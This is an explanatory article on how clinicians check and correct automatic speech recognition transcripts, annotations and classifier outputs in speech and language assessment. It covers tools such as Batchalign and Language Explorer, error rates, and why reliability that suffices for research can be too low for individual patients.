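# Clinician Oversight of Automated Speech Tools in Clinical Screening

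## Speech samples, automated analysis and the clinician's part

Clinicians assess speech and language disorders largely from samples of people talking. Automated speech tools now do parts of that work. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns a recording into text, other programs label the grammar and errors in that text, and some tools also suggest whether the speaker has a disorder. Clinician oversight means that a professional checks and corrects this output before it informs a decision about a patient. This is usually a speech-language pathologist (called a speech and language therapist in some countries), who assesses and treats these disorders.

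A common sample is a description of the Cookie Theft picture, a kitchen scene in which a boy on a tilting stool reaches for cookies while the sink overflows. In *NarraSpace*, Li, Sun and Nakamura (2026) built a system that estimates the probability of Alzheimer's disease from such a description and displays it beside the speaker's own sentences. Under "sink overflow", for instance, the clinician can read one speaker's words, "the water's running out of the sink overflowing". The software counts another speaker's "he's tilting his chair" as a mention of the stool, and the display shows this match.

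The clinician has to decide whether to rely on the probability for this patient, and the test results give some reason for doubt. The system classified 39 of 48 test speakers correctly. When Li and colleagues removed one group of language measures and refitted the system, it again classified 39 correctly, but the result changed for ten people, with five errors corrected and five new ones made. Human transcribers prepared the text for this study, but in a clinic ASR would probably supply it, and the clinician would then have to judge the transcript as well as the probability.

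### What clinicians listen for

Picture description suits assessment because the clinician knows what the picture shows. According to *Lexical markers of disordered speech in primary progressive aphasia and ‘Parkinson-plus’ disorders*, the task has helped distinguish healthy speakers from people with any of several neurodegenerative diseases, and some kinds of aphasia from each other. The instructions are short. In *Digital Phenotyping of Parkinson’s Disease via Natural Language Processing*, examiners showed patients a picture and asked them to "tell me what you see, and try to talk in sentences". Conversations and retold stories also give usable samples. Recording, transcribing and measuring natural speech is called language sample analysis.

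The signs depend on the disorder. Roughly 8% of children have developmental language disorder, which means they have lasting trouble learning language although their development otherwise seems on course. English-speaking children with the disorder often drop the past-tense ending, as in "he jump over a puddle".

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain injury, usually a stroke. Clinicians listen for paraphasias, which are unintended words or sounds used in place of the intended ones. *Aphasia*, a reference page from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, gives "wishdasher" for "dishwasher" as a sound error and "table" for "bed" as a word-choice error.

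In Alzheimer's disease, vocabulary declines more than basic grammar. *Dependency Grammar Approach to the Syntactic Complexity in the Discourse of Alzheimer* cites studies in which patients struggled to find words and used a narrower range of them, yet still built simple sentences correctly. Samanta (2026), in *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, found a similar pattern in the words that influenced a classifier of Cookie Theft picture descriptions. "Going", "okay" and "happening" shifted its estimate toward Alzheimer's, while "window", "sink" and "overflowing" shifted it away. "Chair" and "spilled" were exceptions that also shifted it toward the disease.

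Dysarthria is a disorder of movement in which weak or poorly coordinated muscles make speech unclear. ASHA's *Dysarthria in Adults* lists imprecise consonants, distorted vowels and a flat pitch among its signs. The speaker's words and grammar may be normal, so an accurate transcript can leave out nearly everything the clinician needs to hear.

Depression also shows mainly in delivery. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, most of them on depression, and commonly found slower speech, longer or more frequent pauses and flatter pitch. Only two of the 68 had validated their findings on independent data. In *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, depressed patients paused for a total of about 47 seconds while telling a negative story, against 17 seconds for healthy speakers. But their stories were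 also much longer, about 81 seconds against 31, so on these averages pauses took up between 55% and 60% of the time in both groups. A clinician who saw only the pause total would misjudge how these patients talk.

The same signs can be used in screening, diagnosis or therapy, but each needs different things from a transcript. Screening is a quick test to identify people who need a full assessment. ASHA describes dysarthria screening as pass/fail and stresses that it does not give a diagnosis. To diagnose, the clinician adds a case history, an examination of the speech muscles, tests of comprehension and whatever else is needed to rule out other explanations. Therapy then follows a plan for that person, with records of progress. A wrong transcript at this stage could make a patient seem to improve or decline when nothing has changed.

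### Why clinics want automation

Transcribing a minute of ordinary speech by hand takes 11 minutes on average, a figure cited in *Automation of Language Sample Analysis* (Liu, MacWhinney and colleagues, 2023). Clinical samples can take far longer because the transcriber also has to mark pauses, errors, restarts and nonstandard pronunciations. *Language Sample Analysis With TalkBank* (2022), a guide to a shared database of spoken language and its software, gives the example of a clinician who has perhaps 40 minutes to collect and analyze a child's speech. At the average rate, that is enough time to record and transcribe little more than three minutes of speech, with none left for analysis. The guide still describes language sample analysis as the most complete way to understand a language disorder.

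There are also too few people to do the work. *The Sound of Syntax* (Patel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3.4 million US children have speech disorders that need clinical intervention, about 20 times the number of speech-language pathologists. In the UK, 66,612 children and young people were waiting for speech and language therapy in January 2025, according to National Health Service figures in *Discovery Research on the Success Factors for Schools‐Based Multiple Model Speech*. Almost 21,000 of them had waited more than 18 weeks.

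Software can also make assessments more consistent. Landon (2026), in *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis*, reports that clinicians' ratings of the same patient's symptoms can differ by 30% to 50%. Software can apply the same rule to every recording, which removes one kind of disagreement, but a rule that is wrong for a certain kind of speaker will be wrong every time.

### From recording to suggested classification

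Most tools are chains of programs, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. Batchalign, the system Liu and colleagues describe, is fairly typical up to the point of classification.

The process starts with a recording, and background noise or overlapping talk makes every later step harder. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts the recording into a draft transcript, which a person has not yet checked. Many commercial ASR services delete disfluencies (filled pauses, repetitions, false starts and blocks), which makes meeting notes cleaner but ruins a measure of fluency. Liu and colleagues chose their ASR service partly because it could keep disfluencies. The software then separates the speakers so that the examiner's questions do not count as the patient's speech. In Batchalign, a person confirms which speaker is which.

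Next the software divides the stream of words into utterances, roughly the spoken equivalent of sentences. Programs then annotate the transcript with labels such as parts of speech, pauses or types of speech error. From the labeled text they compute measures such as the average length of an utterance, the variety of words, or the number of expected items the speaker mentioned. Some tools stop there and leave the interpretation to the clinician. Others pass the measures to a classifier, a program trained on data from earlier patients to suggest a category such as "Alzheimer's disease" or "healthy".

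### How to count the errors

The usual yardstick for the ASR step is the word error rate (WER). An expert prepares a reference transcript, a checked record of what the speaker really said, and software compares the draft transcript with it:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

A child says, "um the boy jump up and he took the cookie", and the draft transcript reads "the boy jumped up and he took the cookie jar". Automatic speech recognition (ASR) has deleted "um", substituted "jumped" for "jump" and inserted "jar". Three errors against the ten words spoken give a word error rate (WER) of 30%.

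The formula weights the three errors equally, but a clinician would not. "Jar" is a small hallucination, meaning text that corresponds to nothing the speaker said, and it does little harm here. The missing "um" matters if the clinician is counting disfluencies. "Jumped" could be the worst of the three because it is a normalization error, which replaces disordered speech with the correct form and so hides the symptom the clinician was listening for.

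The suggested classification at the end of the chain needs different measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the tool correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom it correctly clears. Positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the disorder, which is what a clinician wants to know when a result is positive.

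Positive predictive value depends on how common the disorder is among the people tested. One of Samanta's classifiers had a sensitivity of about 79% and a specificity of about 74%. Just over half of the speakers in that dataset had Alzheimer's disease, and at that proportion about 77% of positive results would be correct. If the classifier had the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where one person in ten had the disease, only about a quarter of positive results would be correct.

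### How an early mistake passes down the chain

Dividing speech into utterances incorrectly can distort a language measure even when every word is transcribed correctly. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a speaker says "they get their father" and continues without a break into a 13-word clause about the father climbing a tree to fetch the cat. Ordinary punctuation software treats all 17 words as one utterance. Under the transcription rules for language samples, they are two, with the break before the clause about climbing. The average utterance length is 17 words with the software and 8.5 under the rules, and a clinician who saw only the average could not tell that the division into utterances had affected it.

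Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, traced a more serious failure. They used Whisper, OpenAI's open ASR model, to automate parts of the Syndrom-Kurz-Test, a short dementia test, with recordings of 158 patients at a memory clinic in Nuremberg. In one subtest, patients name a sequence of letters as fast as they can and are scored on their time. The scoring program searched the transcript for the last correct letter. If it found no valid letter, it treated this as no response and entered 60 seconds.

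Patients without cognitive impairment said the letters quickly and fluently, and Whisper often transcribed this unusual speech as repeated text that nobody had spoken. WER in this group reached 105%, which is possible because the number of insertions has no upper limit. The automatic scores correlated only weakly with the experts' scores, at 0.18 (1 would be a perfect correlation), against 0.75 for patients with dementia. Under the 60-second rule, a patient who said the letters quickly could receive the same score as someone who never answered. Each subtest can add as many as 3 points to the total, and a total of 5 puts a patient in the mild impairment category, so one such error could move a healthy patient into it. When Braun and colleagues replaced Whisper on this subtest with a recognizer restricted to the expected kind of answer, the correlation for unimpaired patients rose to 0.91.

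In other tasks, the impaired speakers fare worse. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that people with dementia spoke more quietly, paused for a smaller share of the time and had more shimmer, which is cycle-to-cycle variation in the voice's loudness. All three features were associated with lower ASR accuracy. These errors are hard to average out because they affect some patients more than others.

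The choice of transcription model can also affect the final classification. Samanta transcribed 166 descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture with a smaller and a larger version of Whisper and kept the rest of the analysis the same. With the larger version, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 73.5% to 78.5% for one type of classifier.

However, ASR errors do not always make classification worse. *Beyond Manual Transcripts* (2025) argues that some of them reflect the indistinct and halting speech of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that a classifier can use them as clues. That may well be true, but the errors are still a problem for a clinician who reads the transcript, because a garbled word that improves the classifier's guess is still a false record of what the patient said.

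### Three arrangements of oversight

Clinics can involve the clinician at different points in this chain. In the most cautious arrangement, a clinician checks every transcript, label or score, and can correct or reject it before anyone uses it for the patient. *Digital Phenotyping of Parkinson's Disease via Natural Language Processing* used a similar process, in which Whisper produced draft transcripts and people reviewed them. Some errors remain after review, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output even when it is wrong. Review also takes staff time for every patient, and clinics are short of staff time.

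Under the second arrangement, the clinician checks only the outputs that the software flags as doubtful. Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen (2026), in *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments*, developed a method that could support this. Their recordings come from microphones that children wear all day, which produce far too much audio to transcribe by hand, and the method picks out the utterances that ASR can transcribe reliably. They built it for research, but a clinic could use the same idea to send the remaining utterances to a person. The clinician would still miss any errors that the software didn't flag. For example, if a child says "the boy jump up" and the software transcribes it as "the boy jumped up", it may not flag the error, because the transcribed sentence is clear and plausible.

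In the third arrangement, the tool acts alone, and a clinician supervises it by checking its error rates and samples of its results and by deciding when to withdraw it. This saves the most time, and it is most tempting in screening because a full assessment should catch a false alarm. But when the tool misses a case, the person passes the screen and no clinician has a reason to listen to the recording.

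## How clinicians check and correct automatic transcripts and annotations

Batchalign follows the most cautious of these arrangements, in which a person goes through the whole draft transcript before anyone computes a measure from it. TalkBank, the shared database of spoken language, provides the program for free. Liu and colleagues documented every step of the 2023 version and tested it on recordings of people with mild cognitive impairment, so it is a good workflow to follow from start to finish.

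### From recording to timed draft

The 2023 version sends the recording over the web to Rev AI, a commercial ASR service. Liu and colleagues also evaluated six other commercial systems and one research system. Some commercial services delete disfluencies and write "five dollars" as "$5".

The later steps need the exact words, including every "um" and repetition. One of these steps matches each word in the transcript to a stretch of the recording, so a deleted "um" leaves sound with no matching word. Rev AI lets the user turn off both kinds of change.

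Batchalign then splits the words into utterances. Liu and colleagues trained a language model for this on 165 transcripts, about 1.6 million words, from seminars, office hours, study groups and similar settings at the University of Michigan. Transcribers had already marked the end of every utterance. The model predicts where a full stop or question mark belongs, and the program cuts the text there. Young children and people with dementia speak quite differently from professors and students, so this step is likely to need correction.

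Small programs make the automatic corrections. They code "um" as a filled pause, change "mm-hmm" and "mm-hum" to a single form, and put a marker between repeated words. The codes affect the results because later programs use them to distinguish words from disfluencies.

Next, the user identifies the speakers. Rev AI returns labels such as "Speaker0" and "Speaker1". Batchalign displays the longest utterance under each label, and the user plays it and enters who is talking. This takes two or three minutes. However, each answer applies to every utterance with that label, so if Rev AI has put a few of the child's words under the clinician's label, they stay there until someone hears the mistake.

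Time alignment is the last automatic step before correction. A program called the Montreal Forced Aligner gives each word a start and end time in thousandths of a second, and measures of pausing come from the gaps between words. Up to this point, a 30-minute recording takes about 7 minutes to process, including naming the speakers.

### What the person corrects

The reviewer first runs a format checker, which catches faults such as an utterance that starts earlier than the one before it. Then the reviewer plays the whole recording while following the transcript. The cleanup guide from TalkBank lists what to repair along the way:

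1. Split or join utterances where the software has put the boundaries in the wrong place.
2. Replace full stops with question marks, exclamation marks or the mark for an unfinished utterance.
3. Move utterances to the right speaker.
4. Replace wrong words.
5. Mark repetitions and revisions.
6. Mark fillers and fragments of words.
7. Move a listener's "yeah" or "mhm" into the other person's utterance if the software has given it a separate line.
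8. Mark where each task begins, if the analysis needs it.
9. Exclude off-task remarks from structured tasks such as picture description, but not from free conversation.

The guide warns that ASR often produces a word close to the right one. These errors are the hardest to find by reading, because the sentence still makes sense, and they are the main reason to play all the audio.

Grammatical tagging comes after this correction because a wrong word would also be tagged, carrying the error into later steps. Profiling programs then turn the tagged transcript into clinical measures. Two standard scores for children's grammar, the Developmental Sentence Score and the Index of Productive Syntax, can take a trained person up to an hour to compute by hand, but the software computes them in less than a minute. Another program, CoreLex, counts how many of the expected words a speaker used, such as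 "slipper" and "pumpkin" in the story of Cinderella.

### A worked correction

Suppose a six-year-old describes a picture of a dog and a duck, and the software assigns all three lines of this draft transcript to the child.

| Draft transcript | Corrected transcript | What the clinician did |
|---|---|---|
| the dog chased the duck and the the duck goes in the water | the dog chase the duck / and the the duck go in the water | Split the line in two and restored the verbs the child used |
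| and the dog um he got all wet | um he got all wet | Moved "and the dog" to the clinician, who had asked it as a question |
| can I have a drink | (excluded) | Marked the remark as off-task |

Mean length of utterance is the number of words divided by the number of utterances. Batchalign has already marked "um" and the repeated "the", so neither counts. That leaves 24 words in three utterances in the draft, a mean of 8.0. Splitting the first line makes four utterances and lowers the mean to 6.0. Moving the clinician's question out of the child's speech removes three words and lowers the mean to 5.25. Excluding the request for a drink leaves 16 words in three utterances, a mean of about 5.3.

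Corrections lowered the child's average by a third, but none of those corrections involved a misheard word. The two misheard words, "chased" and "goes", are normalization errors. Correcting them doesn't change the average, but it shows that the child left out both verb endings, which the draft had included.

Nothing in the draft transcript looks wrong, because "And the dog um he got all wet" could easily be one child's sentence. The clinician has to hear the recording to know that two people were speaking.

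### The 2023 evaluation

Liu and colleagues tested Batchalign on just over 10 hours of recordings from 38 people with mild cognitive impairment and 21 healthy controls of similar age and education. Researchers interviewed them over Zoom and asked them to describe pictures, retell Cinderella and explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The body of the article reports a word error rate of 3.6% for patients and 2.4% for controls, but the abstract gives 3.4% for patients. Both rates were measured on a random 1% of the words, about 264 from patients and 204 from controls, so there were only nine or ten errors for patients and five for controls. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 6.6% for patients and 1% to 5.5% for controls, and the data can't establish that the two groups differ.

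Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each word as independent, while ASR errors tend to cluster in particular speakers. The sample averaged only about seven words per patient, too few to show whether the software had failed badly on any one patient. The average patient spoke about 695 words, so a WER of 3.6% would mean about 25 errors in that patient's transcript.

Utterance splitting was less accurate. Liu and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the software's boundaries that were right) with recall (the share of the true boundaries that it found). The score was 86.9% for patients and 85.1% for controls. The precision and recall reported for patients, 86.2% and 90.0%, would give 88.1%, but this small discrepancy doesn't change the overall finding.

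The software split utterances too often, so precision was lower than recall in both groups. Based on the published figures, it placed about 109 boundaries for every 100 real ones in the controls and about 104 in the patients. Mean length of utterance in an uncorrected draft would therefore be about 8% too low for controls and 4% too low for patients. Comparing the groups without correcting the drafts would understate any advantage the controls had on this measure.

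The reference transcripts for this test were corrected versions of Batchalign's drafts. This method is common and economical, but it inflates the software's measured accuracy because any mistake the corrector missed counts as a right answer.

To check time alignment, annotators listened to the audio segment that the software had matched to each sampled word. The segment contained all or most of the right word for 93.7% of 555 words from controls and 85.2% of 217 words from people with cognitive impairment (the abstract gives 83%). Most of the errors in the patients' speech involved one-syllable words, for which the rate fell to 78.7%. These errors may well survive human correction, because the cleanup checklist mostly covers words, speakers and utterances, and the format checker can confirm that the times are in order but not that they are right. A clinician who wants to measure pauses needs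 to check some of the timings separately.

Correcting a 30-minute recording took 60 to 90 minutes. Liu and colleagues put the total at under 2 hours, compared with about 10 hours by hand, or 20 minutes of work per minute of speech. At the average of 11 minutes that they cite for ordinary speech, the same recording would take five and a half hours by hand, and the saving would be nearer two thirds than four fifths. CHILDES (2023), TalkBank's child language project, gave a similar working figure of about four times the length of the recording, which would be two hours here.

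### Speakers the tool does not suit, and what has changed

Liu and colleagues recommended the 2023 version mainly for conversations between two English-speaking adults without marked problems of articulation or speech sounds. They advised against it for people with:

- phonological disorders, which affect the pattern of speech sounds
- fluent aphasia with frequent paraphasias
- global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension
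- apraxia of speech, a difficulty in planning the movements of speech
- logopenic primary progressive aphasia, a progressive disease in which people struggle to find words and repeat sentences

They also described stuttering and disordered articulation in adults as major challenges for ASR. Their early tests were more encouraging for people with dementia, traumatic brain injury, right-hemisphere damage or Parkinson's disease, and for children aged four and older without clear speech-sound problems.

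The list excludes many of the people speech-language pathologists see, but it makes clinical sense. A paraphasia such as "wishdasher" is not in any ASR vocabulary, and the closest real word, "dishwasher", is the one the patient failed to say. If nearly every line needs correction, the clinician may save little time by starting from an automatic draft and may be more likely to leave a plausible wrong word in place.

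Much of the software has changed since then, and TalkBank's current instructions explicitly replace the 2023 description. Users can now choose between Rev AI and Whisper, which runs on their own computer and so avoids sending a patient's voice to an outside company. TalkBank reports that its adjusted Whisper performs nearly as well as Rev AI, and seemingly better in Spanish. But Whisper is much slower and does not separate speakers, so the reviewer has to do more of that separation. TalkBank's *Batchalign2*, the program's current package page, lists transcription, alignment and grammatical tagging as separate commands, so a clinic can correct the transcript before running the tagger.

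TalkBank has also tuned a version of Whisper to keep filled pauses, restarts and stuttering in its transcripts. On the page describing the model, *CHATWhisper-en*, TalkBank promises evaluation figures but gives none. The training recordings are control samples from AphasiaBank, TalkBank's aphasia collection, so the model has probably been trained on little or no aphasic speech.

The program also changes often. PyPI (2026), the public index from which users install it, lists 40 releases between October 21, 2025 and April 3, 2026. A clinic that installs Batchalign today therefore can't assume that the 2023 error rates apply, but it can measure its own with Batchalign's command for comparing ASR output with human transcripts. Recording the version used for each patient would also help, because a change in the software between two visits could otherwise look like a change in the patient.

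### Why a correct transcript can still have wrong tags

Annotations can still be wrong after a clinician corrects the words in a transcript, because the tagging program works from the text and many English words can be more than one part of speech. TalkBank's cleanup guide says tagged files will pass the format check, but users should still examine them because tagging is "never 100% accurate". The guide has nine items on repairing a transcript but almost nothing on how to review the tags.

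In 2012, MacWhinney reported in *Morphosyntactic Analysis of the CHILDES and TalkBank Corpora* that TalkBank's older part-of-speech tagger was right for 98% of words in adult speech and 97% in child speech. At 97%, a child's 150-word story would contain four or five wrong tags. These errors would hardly affect a count of nouns, but they could easily change the count of a rare form that the child used twice.

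The newer Batchalign uses a different program, Stanza, which follows a grammatical scheme called Universal Dependencies. *Morphosyntactic Analysis for CHILDES* (2024) explains that the scheme appeals to researchers because they need one consistent set of labels to compare how children learn different languages.

Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CAIT*, tested Stanza and other programs on 9,591 hand-checked sentences from conversations between children and adults. They measured the share of words that each program linked to the right word with the right grammatical label. In "the dog chased the duck", for example, "duck" should be linked to "chased" and labelled as its object. The standard version of Stanza scored 85.2%, so about one word in seven had a wrong link or label. A program they trained on child-adult conversation scored 92.5%.

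Many of Stanza's errors involved the features that make a transcript clinically useful. When a speaker restarted a phrase, as in "I'm sure I'm sure", Stanza often gave the abandoned fragment a grammatical role, which could distort the analysis of the rest of the sentence. It treated lists such as "purple blue green" as a noun with adjectives. It could also label a name that a parent used to get a child's attention as the object of a verb. A general-purpose tagger is therefore most likely to make errors on the restarts that a careful reviewer has preserved.

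Training on the right kind of speech helps, but Padovani and colleagues doubt it can remove all the errors. They also built a program that sorts utterances into types such as questions, commands and fragments. When it used their own grammar program, it classified 92.3% of a varied test set correctly. Some of the remaining cases can't be classified from text alone, such as a question that differs from a statement only in intonation, so the person reviewing the annotations may also need the recording.

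Disfluency labels have a similar weakness. Batchalign marks any repeated wording as a repetition, so a child who says "a big big dog" for emphasis could appear to have stumbled. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026), a study of ASR that users can switch to word-for-word output, also assigns labels by surface pattern. A trailing hyphen means a cut-off word, a doubled word means a repetition, and anything else, including self-corrections and restarts, is labeled "other". These rules suit a large test of software, but a clinician assessing a person who stutters would want to sort the "other" category by ear.

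### Correcting the transcript and then the tags

*The development of a digital story-retell elicitation and analysis tool* (Bright, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) describes Language Explorer, an app designed to let clinicians review annotations. A child watches a story and then retells it, and automatic speech recognition produces a draft transcript. The clinician accepts or corrects each word, divides the text into utterances, and marks false starts, mispronunciations and anything another person said. The app then colors the words by part of speech, and the clinician can change those labels too.

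This design came partly from workshops with clinicians, who wanted familiar measures they could trace back to the transcript. They did not want a "black-box" system that gives a score without a clear method.

Bright and colleagues tested the app on stories from 599 UK children aged four to seven. Research associates, all qualified speech and language therapists, also transcribed and coded the stories by hand. Agreement between the app and the therapists was good or excellent for 41 of 44 language measures. It was 0.97 for the regular past tense, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 for present progressives, such as "is running", and 0.21 for relative pronouns, such as "who" in "the boy who found the map". A clinician who relied on the app's overall agreement could therefore be quite wrong about a child's use of relative clauses. The clinical version of the app includes instructions on which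 measures to check by hand.

These results depend on a person having corrected the transcript first. For instance, the perfect agreement on the number of utterances is unsurprising when a person sets the utterance boundaries. The study also excluded children with a known communication disorder, so the high score for past-tense endings comes from children who mostly use them and may not hold for the children a clinician is worried about.

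The app also rates how well a child tells the story, which human raters struggled to score consistently. At first the research associates agreed only moderately with their lead colleague (0.46 to 0.59), and they needed clearer definitions and more training before they could produce ratings to train the software. A clinician may therefore have good reason to disagree with the app about how well a child described a character's feelings.

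### How much time correction takes

The other published workflows have saved time too, though the amount depends on what the reviewer has to repair.

In *A Script and Tutorial for Using Rev AI's Automatic Speech Transcription*, Broeren, Gu and colleagues (2025) used Rev AI to transcribe recordings of mothers reading with their preschool children. It got about 90% of the 11,509 words right. It most often confused the speakers when the child was talking, and it sometimes missed the child's utterances or attributed them to the mother, which is a problem in a clinic because the child's words are usually the ones that matter.

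In *Autoscribe*, Barrett, Wynn and colleagues (2025) worked with conversations in which each speaker had a separate microphone channel. Their software uses Whisper with a prompt full of "um", "uh" and half-finished phrases, which encourages it to transcribe them. The prompt worked, but its effect was perhaps too strong, since extra "um"s were among the most common errors in the drafts. A clinician who counts disfluencies would have to remove the false ones as well as add the missing ones.

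| Workflow | Speech | By hand | Correcting a draft | Correction per minute of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batchalign (Liu and colleagues) | Older adults, 30 minutes | About 10 hours | 60–90 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Speech Transcriber (Broeren and colleagues) | Mother and preschooler, 11 minutes | 72 minutes | 22 minutes, or 33 with TalkBank's formatting | 2–3 minutes |
| Autoscribe (Barrett and colleagues) | Adults, 10 minutes | 133 minutes | 38 minutes | About 4 minutes |
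| Autoscribe (Barrett and colleagues) | Ages 9–14, about 8 minutes | 156 minutes | 45 minutes | About 5 minutes |

The Autoscribe times include carefully adjusting where each stretch of speech starts and ends, which some clinical uses would not need. Even so, clinics would probably get worse results than the table shows, because research staff did the work and the only speakers with disorders in the studies were people with mild cognitive impairment.

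If correcting a transcript took three minutes per minute of speech, a clinician with 40 minutes for a child's language sample could collect ten minutes of speech instead of about three. Ten minutes is a useful sample, but the clinician would still have no time left to review the tags or interpret the results.

With Rev AI, at least, a clinician who tried to save time by reviewing only the words with low confidence scores would miss errors and check many words that were already right. The service scores each word between 0 and 1, and Broeren and colleagues found errors among words that scored above 0.94 and many correct words with low scores. They recommend against using the scores to judge accuracy.

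### Clinicians' marks as input to the software

Clinicians normally review a transcript after the software has finished, but their annotations can also help the software produce it. Speech-language pathologists often count disfluencies live while a person who stutters reads a story aloud. In *Using Clinician Annotations to Improve Automatic Speech Recognition of Stuttered Speech* (2016), Heeman, Lunsford and colleagues used these live annotations to improve the transcript.

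Their ASR program kept a network of possible word sequences, whereas most programs output only the best one. If the clinician had marked a word repetition, a second program raised the scores of sequences that contained a repeated word at about that time and lowered the scores of the others. The second program allowed for the delay in clinicians' marks, which came on average 1.8 seconds after a listener could first have noticed the disfluency. It also allowed for disfluencies that clinicians missed and types they tend to confuse.

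In the test, five speech-language pathologists marked recordings of children aged 8 to 12. The word error rate (WER) fell from 7.27% to 6.92%, and it fell for all five pathologists. This is about one fewer error per 290 words, which a clinician would hardly notice in a short reading. The best sequence in the network would have had a WER of 2.62%, so the marks produced less than a tenth of the possible improvement. The method also requires knowing the text in advance, so it cannot be used for conversation or most language samples.

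In the development recordings, a slow and careful annotation contained 713 disfluencies, counting each recording once for every clinician who marked it. Clinicians marking live missed 340 of them (48%) and gave the right type for only 262. They missed 115 of 186 prolongations, in which the speaker stretches a sound. The slow annotator had no clinical training, and some of the disfluencies counted as missed may be ones that a clinician would reasonably ignore. Still, live listening is clearly not good enough as the only check on a transcript. Heeman and colleagues planned for this by including a final step in which the clinician replays and corrects selected passages.

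### Who does the correcting

In most of this research, someone other than the patient's clinician corrects the transcript. Trained research assistants corrected the Autoscribe drafts. Undergraduate assistants produced the hand transcripts for Broeren and colleagues, who note that junior researchers often do this work because it is so laborious. Qualified therapists prepared the transcripts for Language Explorer, but they worked as researchers, with training and regular checks on their agreement. In clinical use, the treating clinician does this work between appointments, usually without a second person to check it.

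A trained transcriber knows the conventions and has time to replay a difficult passage, but may not recognize a clinical sign. For example, a silent block in stuttering can sound like an ordinary pause. *Lost in Transcription* (2024) describes a related problem with FluencyBank, TalkBank's collection of stuttered speech. The existing transcripts had wrong words and wrong timings, so speech-language pathologists with expertise in stuttering relabeled 1,373 utterances before the researchers used them to test ASR.

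The treating clinician is better placed to recognize these signs and may remember what the patient was trying to say. But a clinician who remembers that the patient meant "dishwasher" may accept that word in the draft without noticing that the patient said something else. The clinician also has the least time to play the whole recording. Researchers need to observe clinics to find out how many errors clinicians miss.

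Transcription software settings can remove clinical information before anyone starts correcting the draft. Barrett and colleagues set their software to remove partial words, which was reasonable for a study of ordinary conversation. With the same setting, if a person who stutters said "b- b- ball", the draft would contain only "ball". The clinician would have to hear the missing sounds and add them to the transcript.

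## Why an error rate that suits research can be too high for one patient

At the word error rate (WER) that Liu and colleagues measured for Batchalign, an average patient's transcript would contain about 25 errors. A researcher who averages results from hundreds of patients can often tolerate that many, but a clinician with one patient often can't, mostly for arithmetical reasons.

### Errors cancel in a group

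Suppose software counts filled pauses, and its count for each speaker is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4. About two thirds of the counts then fall within 4 of the truth. Some are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel when a researcher averages the counts:

error in the group average = error in one person's count ÷ √(number of people)

The average count of filled pauses is off by about 0.4 for 100 speakers and about 0.2 for 400. But a patient who said "um" ten times could easily get a count of 6 or 14, no matter how many other people the software has analyzed.

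Group research can use a very noisy test if the group is large enough. The usual measure of noise is reliability, the share (from 0 to 1) of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, considered a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between two groups. The researcher needs 42 people if the test is perfectly reliable, and 388 if its reliability is .10, meaning that nine tenths of the variation is noise. Ellis concludes that any reliability above zero is enough for this purpose if the researcher can recruit enough people.

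A clinician assessing one patient can't reduce error by recruiting more people, but can record the patient several times and average the results. *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults* (2024) tested this with repeated recordings of healthy adults. Only one feature, voice pitch, reached a reliability of .75 from a single sample. Reliability generally rose as the researchers averaged more samples.

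The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much averaging several samples improves reliability. If one sample has a reliability of .80, the average of five has a reliability of (5 × .80) ÷ (1 + 4 × .80), or about .95. At three minutes of work per minute of speech, five ten-minute samples would take two and a half hours to correct. Averaging also reduces only the errors that vary between recordings. If the software mistranscribes a patient's slurred consonants the same way every time, the average of five recordings will contain the same mistake.

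### How precise one score is

The standard error of measurement converts reliability into the units of the test:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The standard error of measurement estimates how far a person's score typically falls from their average over many repetitions of the test. Many language tests use a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The table shows how this error affects the interpretation of a child's score of 75 on such a scale.

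| Reliability | Standard error | 95% range around a score of 75 | Smallest change that stands out from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | 6.7 points | 62 to 88 | 18.6 points |
| .90 | 4.7 points | 66 to 84 | 13.1 points |
| .95 | 3.4 points | 68 to 82 | 9.3 points |

If the clinic offers therapy to children who score below 85, the score of 75 is enough to decide whether to offer it when the test's reliability is .95. It isn't enough when the reliability is .80, because the child's true score could plausibly be 88.

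The last column matters for therapy because a comparison between two visits contains the error of both scores. The smallest detectable difference is therefore 1.96 × √2 × the standard error, as Matheson (2019) explains in *We need to talk about reliability*. At a reliability of .80, a child would have to gain about 19 points for the clinician to be 95% confident that the gain was more than noise. For the average of 100 children, a gain of 1.9 points would be enough.

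This difference can determine how clinicians should use a test. *The Otitis Media-6 questionnaire* (2013) examined a questionnaire about children's middle ear disease. The questionnaire's reliability was acceptable, but a change of up to about a fifth of the range on one scale, or a quarter on another, was within normal variability. The paper recommended the questionnaire for groups but warned that it could be problematic for individual patients.

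### How high reliability should be

The best-known reliability thresholds come from the psychologist Jum Nunnally. According to Matheson's summary, Nunnally accepted .70 as a minimum for basic research and considered .80 adequate. For important decisions based on scores, he set the minimum at .90 and considered .95 adequate. *Assessing Risk of Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials for Autism Spectrum Disorder* quotes Nunnally's warning that in many applied settings .80 "is not nearly high enough".

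These numbers are conventions, and the arguments for them are fairly thin. Ellis notes that many textbooks give the subject a few paragraphs and rely on intuition. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015), in *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, object to using any such cutoff for individuals. They argue that reliability describes a group of scores, and that anyone who wants to know how precisely a test measures one person should look at the standard error.

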